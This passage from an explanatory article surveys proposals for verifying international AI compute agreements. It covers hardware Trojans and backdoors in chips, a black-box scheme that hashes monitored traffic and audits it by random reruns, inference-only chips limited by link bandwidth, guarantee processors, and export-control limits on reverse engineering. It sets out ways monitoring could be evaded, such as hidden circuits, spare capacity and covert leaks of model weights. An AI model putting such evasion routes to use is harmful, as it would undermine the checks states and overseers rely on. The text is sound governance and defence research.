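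*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the more serious threat from governments is a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or fabrication, which would spread through an entire production run. Such a backdoor is easier to catch than a single modified chip in that every sample would contain it, but the inspector would still have to recognise it. For such cases, the paper follows the example of nuclear inspections and aims only for an attack to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, for instance by cutting through a chip or spotting inconsistencies in a registry.

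### Observing chips from outside

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya recommends that researchers give much lower priority to AI chips that two rival states can both trust. He doubts that anyone can rule out every attack on advanced silicon. One published hardware Trojan changes only the dopants, the impurities that determine a transistor's electrical behaviour. It adds no gates and leaves the layout unchanged, so a netlist recovered from microscope images would probably look normal.

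Cankaya also draws on nuclear arms control, where researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust. By his account, they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He cites a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

He would treat the AI chips as black boxes and record what goes in and out:

1. Inspectors enclose a group of AI chips, perhaps a few hundred, so that data can pass only through monitored optical fibres.
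2. A splitter sends a copy of the light to a network tap. The tap computes hashes of the traffic and sends them to the inspecting state. A hash is a short code that anyone can recompute from the original data but can't feasibly turn back into it. The owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspecting state chooses some of the hashes at random. The owner must put the matching data into a sealed auditing environment inside its own data centre.
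4. At least three computing systems in that environment rerun the work and check it against the agreed rules. The owner trusts one of them, the inspecting state another, and a third party the last. A result leaves the room only if all of them agree.

If the owner declared that the chips were answering customers with an approved model when they were running a different one, the rerun would produce different text. For this check to work, a rerun of honestly declared work has to match the original output exactly, even though chips can round numbers differently. Cankaya proposes that the owner record the details that affect rounding, such as the chip model, the software versions and the number of requests the chips processed together.

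Each side needs to trust only its own processors, and those can be simple. An ordinary AI chip can rerun the heavy calculation, while a small secure device holds the owner's claimed result and makes the comparison. The AI chip never receives the claimed result, so it can't copy it. The only parts that both sides have to inspect, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibres, contain no digital logic.

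The chip's maker discloses nothing, while the owner discloses the hashes and, after a challenge, a minimal verdict. The owner's models and its customers' data stay on site. To make sure the tap doesn't leak anything, the owner receives a copy of everything the tap sends and retransmits the signal with its own equipment, which removes information hidden in the signal's timing or light. A malicious device could still leak one bit through a deliberate failure, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

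Random checks keep the cost down. The probability of catching at least one false report is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the share of reports that are false, and n is the number checked. If 0.1 percent are false, 3,000 checks will catch at least one about 95 percent of the time. The same formula applies to dissecting a random sample of chips, but dissection destroys every chip sampled, while checking reports takes only computing time.

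The scheme provides little evidence about the chip's contents. A shutdown circuit that is waiting for a signal sends no traffic, so the scheme would have nothing to record until someone used the circuit. This gap may not matter much if the purpose is to stop the owner from secretly training a model, because a hidden function is of little use to the owner unless its results can get out. The gap would matter a lot to a state that had bought its chips from the other side.

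Undeclared circuits could also weaken two of Cankaya's supporting checks, which depend on knowing the hardware's true capacity. One compares the work the chips did with the amount they could have done, and the other erases a machine's memory by filling it with random data. An owner that could secretly switch on spare circuits, like the disabled SMs and cache on the H200's die, would have computing power and storage that the checks didn't account for. The amounts are small on an H200, but a maker could design a chip with more in reserve.

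Perhaps the most serious objection to observing from outside is that it requires verifying the building instead of the chip, and that is also hard. Harack and colleagues point out that, to prove a data centre has no hidden connection to the outside, its owner would have to show that none of the hardware inside can send an unmonitored signal. This gets harder as transmitters shrink. Cankaya doesn't expect to eliminate secret communication and thinks that keeping it below kilobits per second is much more achievable. At 1,000 bits per second, a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years to leak, but about 11 megabytes of data could still escape each day, enough for well over a million words of text.

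Others are more cautious about how soon such methods could be ready. Baker and colleagues note that the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware next to the AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, calls AI verification research "nascent" and says that until the technology matures, inspectors might have to stay on site continuously or owners might have to switch chips off.

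Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware. His draft lists many gaps, and he published it largely to invite corrections. It doesn't specify how to install the taps securely or supply them with power. He knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic the way he needs, and nobody has built a fixed-circuit version of the filter that would remove hidden signals. The two sides would also need a way to tell cheating from a malfunction. Training is harder to monitor than ordinary use, because the chips exchange far more data and the enclosure might have to cover a whole cluster.

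Cryptography might eventually replace the auditing environment. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner could prove that it had run a computation correctly without revealing the private data. Producing these proofs is still slow. In one test that Cankaya cites, proving a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) took 803 seconds on one graphics card.

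### Chips that can run AI but not train it

An agreement might ban large training runs but allow inference, the use of existing models. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier verification report notes that most chips that can run AI can also train it, so a promise to use them only for inference needs checking. The earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), lists inference-only chips among the mechanisms whose development has to start early. An audit of such a chip would have to find any undeclared ability to train models.

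It would be hard to recognise in the arithmetic. When a neural network runs, each layer multiplies its inputs x by a grid of weights W. Training adds two more multiplications, which use an error signal g to work out how the inputs and weights should change:

running the layer: y = Wx

change for the inputs: Wᵀg

change for the weights: gxᵀ

(The raised T means rows and columns are swapped.) All three consist of multiplying and adding, so finding a multiply-accumulate array in a netlist wouldn't show whether the chip could train. Scher and Thiergart discuss the related idea of using software to block backpropagation, the part of training that calculates these changes. They rate its feasibility as low, estimate that it would take two to 15 years, and say it may be impossible.

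They are more optimistic about limiting the connections between chips. Large-scale training uses thousands of chips that repeatedly exchange updates for the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one full set of updates is 200 gigabytes. Chips that answer questions only have to send out text, at a few bytes per token. Inspectors could therefore let groups of, say, 128 chips have fast links with one another but only a slow link to everything else. At one megabyte per second, one set of updates would take more than two days to cross the slow link, while text would pass easily.

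Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take three to five years to build this limit into chips, but only one to two years to impose it with ordinary network equipment, physical inspections and cameras. The network version protects confidentiality better, because the owner shows inspectors its cabling but not its code. It also avoids most of the audit problem, because inspectors can look at the cables instead of having to establish that the silicon has no extra links that someone could enable later. Scher and Thiergart concede that better methods for training across distant chips could make either version ineffective.

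### Separate guarantee processors

Another proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a small secure processor beside each AI chip to enforce the rules. According to Scher and Thiergart, the processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, control which other chips it can communicate with, or let it run only work that has an approved signature. A protective enclosure could destroy the AI chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

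Harack and colleagues like this approach because inspectors need to verify only the hardware around the AI chip. The chip's maker can keep its design secret, while the developers of the guarantee processor disclose theirs to both sides. The guarantee processor still needs auditing, since a hidden circuit in it could let forbidden work through, leak secrets or shut down a rival's data centre. But it could be far smaller than an accelerator, and its designers could use an older production process that inspectors know how to image.

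Netlist analysis seems more useful for this proposal than for any other. The inspectors would have a public design to compare with the chip, and Efe and colleagues have turned the netlists of small processors back into readable code. But Cankaya's objection still applies, because a processor that can run varied checks is probably more complicated than anything nuclear researchers managed to make trustworthy to both sides.

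*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the proposal's designers concede that "early versions may need to compromise on security". It adds that such proposals tend to ignore the chip area, power and design effort needed to stop secrets from leaking through measurable signals, such as power use. Smartcards and payment terminals have shown that this protection requires extra resources.

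### Legal limits on sharing tools and data

States that wanted to inspect each other's chips would also need permission to share what they use and what they find. Karadağ and colleagues write that licence terms, non-disclosure agreements and export controls restrict hardware reverse engineering. Researchers often can't tell which results they may publish, so they sometimes describe their methods too vaguely for others to repeat them.

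Karadağ and colleagues' main example is the European Union's export rules for dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses. They say that open-source tools for reverse-engineering chips could fall under these rules, though they don't claim that every such tool would. Developers of the tools covered would need explicit approval to export them. Even the possibility would complicate a joint inspection, because inspectors from different countries would need to run the same software and check each other's results. A treaty could include an exemption, but the governments would have to negotiate it, and each would be giving its rival a tool for copying chips.

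Karadağ and colleagues want governments to loosen export controls enough to allow public research and education, without lifting them altogether. They cite Ghidra, a government-backed open-source tool for reverse-engineering software, to show that such tools can flourish despite their military uses. They also ask chip companies to license some less critical designs for testing and publication. They acknowledge that governments with strong chip industries may resist looser controls, especially for the most advanced technology, and that manufacturers may have little incentive to release realistic commercial designs. AI accelerators are among the chips for which governments and manufacturers are least likely to make exceptions.
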